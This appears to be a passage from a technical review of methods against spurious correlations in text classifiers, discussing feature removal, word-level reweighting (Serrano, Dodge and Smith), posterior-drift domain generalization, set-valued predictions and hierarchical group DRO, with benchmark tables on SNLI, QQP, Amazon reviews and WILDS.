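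A second danger is that the model will rely more on other spurious features. On photographs of celebrities, a model that could no longer use hair colour became slightly more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings. Likewise, a rating model that can't use exclamation marks might rely more on length.

More data may reduce the problem. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew, so the effect could be much smaller with hundreds of thousands of Amazon reviews than with 500 comments. Khani and Liang also propose using the model with the feature to label more texts, then training a model without the feature on both the original and the new labels. This raised average accuracy from 82.5 to 83.2 percent on the celebrity photographs, where the model with the feature reached 83.5 percent, and from 89.0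 to 89.6 percent on the comments.

### Balancing thousands of words can leave a model biased

A developer might instead try to balance every word at once, so that no single word predicts the label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith did this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) by giving each training example its own weight. They used SNLI, QNLI (a related dataset built from questions) and QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates).

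The table shows how far the labels of texts with a given word were from balanced, on average, in percentage points. The last two columns give a similar measure for a sample of 200 two-word phrases:

| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
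| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The weights made single words less predictive but made phrases more predictive. They failed completely on MultiNLI, where they raised the imbalance of single words from a small 2.2 points to 8.4.

Serrano and colleagues tested whether the trained models were still biased by taking the words most strongly linked to each label and comparing accuracy on test examples where such a word came with its usual label and examples where it came with another. RoBERTa models trained on the weighted versions of SNLI and QQP still did significantly better on examples with the usual label. The RoBERTa models trained on weighted QNLI showed no clear evidence of bias, but the evidence was already mixed before weighting. Smaller models trained from scratch remained biased on all three datasets, so pretraining on other text can't be the only cause of the bias.

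One reason may be that the data lack variety. In SNLI, the word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To bring contradictions down to a third of the total weight, each of those 13 examples would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The model would learn little from 13 sentence pairs about how people use "nobody" in other contexts. It may also recover from phrases the links to labels that the weights removed from single words.

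These results are somewhat weaker than they sound. The weights removed less than a third of the imbalance in SNLI, so we should expect some remaining bias. QQP is a better test because its imbalance fell by more than two thirds. The statistical test also measures how sure we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is. Finally, examples with unusual labels may be harder or more often mislabelled, which would lower accuracy on them even if the model used no shortcut.

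Still, the experiment is evidence against relying on weights alone. Its weights targeted thousands of named words, yet most of the models stayed biased. DRU targets no feature, so there is even less reason to assume that it removes a particular one. It would also have the same lack of variety if only a few reviewers went against a shortcut.

### Robust training methods from 2025 and 2026

Two methods from 2025 have been through tests on natural groups of text, and neither tries to remove a spurious feature. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* argues that a model should know something about the group, because people can give the same text different ratings. The paper proves that information about the reviewer reduces the lowest achievable error rate by at least

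$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely ratings, given the text and the reviewer information, and $\epsilon$ is how often the best prediction for a text would change if the reviewer information were different. If $\gamma$ is 20 percentage points and $\epsilon$ is 30 percent, the error rate would fall by at least 3 percentage points.

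On new Amazon reviewers, adding 20 of the person's other reviews raised average accuracy from 72.2 to 73.4 percent and the 10th percentile from 55.1 to 56.4 percent. These gains are small, but they are unusual in that both figures improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* also quotes 10th-percentile results from the official WILDS leaderboard for models based on DistilBERT:

| Method | Average | 10th percentile |
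|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.0 | 54.2 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples | 70.7 | 54.7 |

Only LISA beats standard training at the 10th percentile, by half a point, and its average is lower. Standard training is therefore a reasonable choice when the feature is unknown, and anyone who proposes a more complex method should compare it with a well-tuned standard model.

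The same paper reports a far larger gain on sentences that several people had labelled for sentiment. Adding facts about the annotator, such as age and where they grew up, raised accuracy from 49.1 to 90.5 percent. Demographic facts alone probably don't explain so large a gain. A detailed profile could also identify an individual annotator, which the model could use as a shortcut if the same people labelled both training and test sentences.

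The other method lets the model give more than one answer. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) train a model to return a set of labels, such as "four or five stars". The set should contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time for every label in every training group, while staying as small as possible. They tested the method on new Amazon reviewers and three image datasets. A set of labels suits a review like "Does what it should", which could mean four stars from one person and five from another.

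But a prediction set can hide a shortcut, because a model that relies on exclamation marks may still include the right rating if the set is wide enough. Tsibulsky and colleagues also dropped every combination of group and label with fewer than 100 examples. For Amazon, that leaves only reviewers who gave the same rating at least 100 times, and they are not typical customers.

Most other recent tests on text use groups that people defined by naming a feature. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) needs no group labels for training, but evaluates its method on MultiNLI and CivilComments. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses 16 groups from CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava used benchmark groups to check retraining on the features they discovered.

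A natural group may have only a few examples, and they may represent it badly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* addresses this problem with a hierarchical version of group DRO. It trains the model to withstand small changes to its internal representation of each example, and allows larger changes in smaller groups. For one test, the researchers changed the blond men in CelebA so that none wore glasses in the training data and all did in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for group DRO. A reviewer's next 75 reviews may differ from the last 75 in a similar way, but the researchers tested the method only on images with known spurious features and left text to future work.

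Some recent studies use natural groups, but of images. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) studies handwritten character recognition and treats 100 writers as groups. This resembles grouping reviews by reviewer, but the differences in style are in handwriting.

*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) compares two natural groupings of the same cell images. With strong group weighting, a model scored 42.3 percent when the images were grouped by the plate that held the cells, and 52.5 percent when they were grouped by cell type. The paper concludes that very fine groups break up the training signal, and that the groups' relevance to the task also matters. For reviews, this is a reason to try grouping by product category as well as by reviewer before deciding that group weighting doesn't help.
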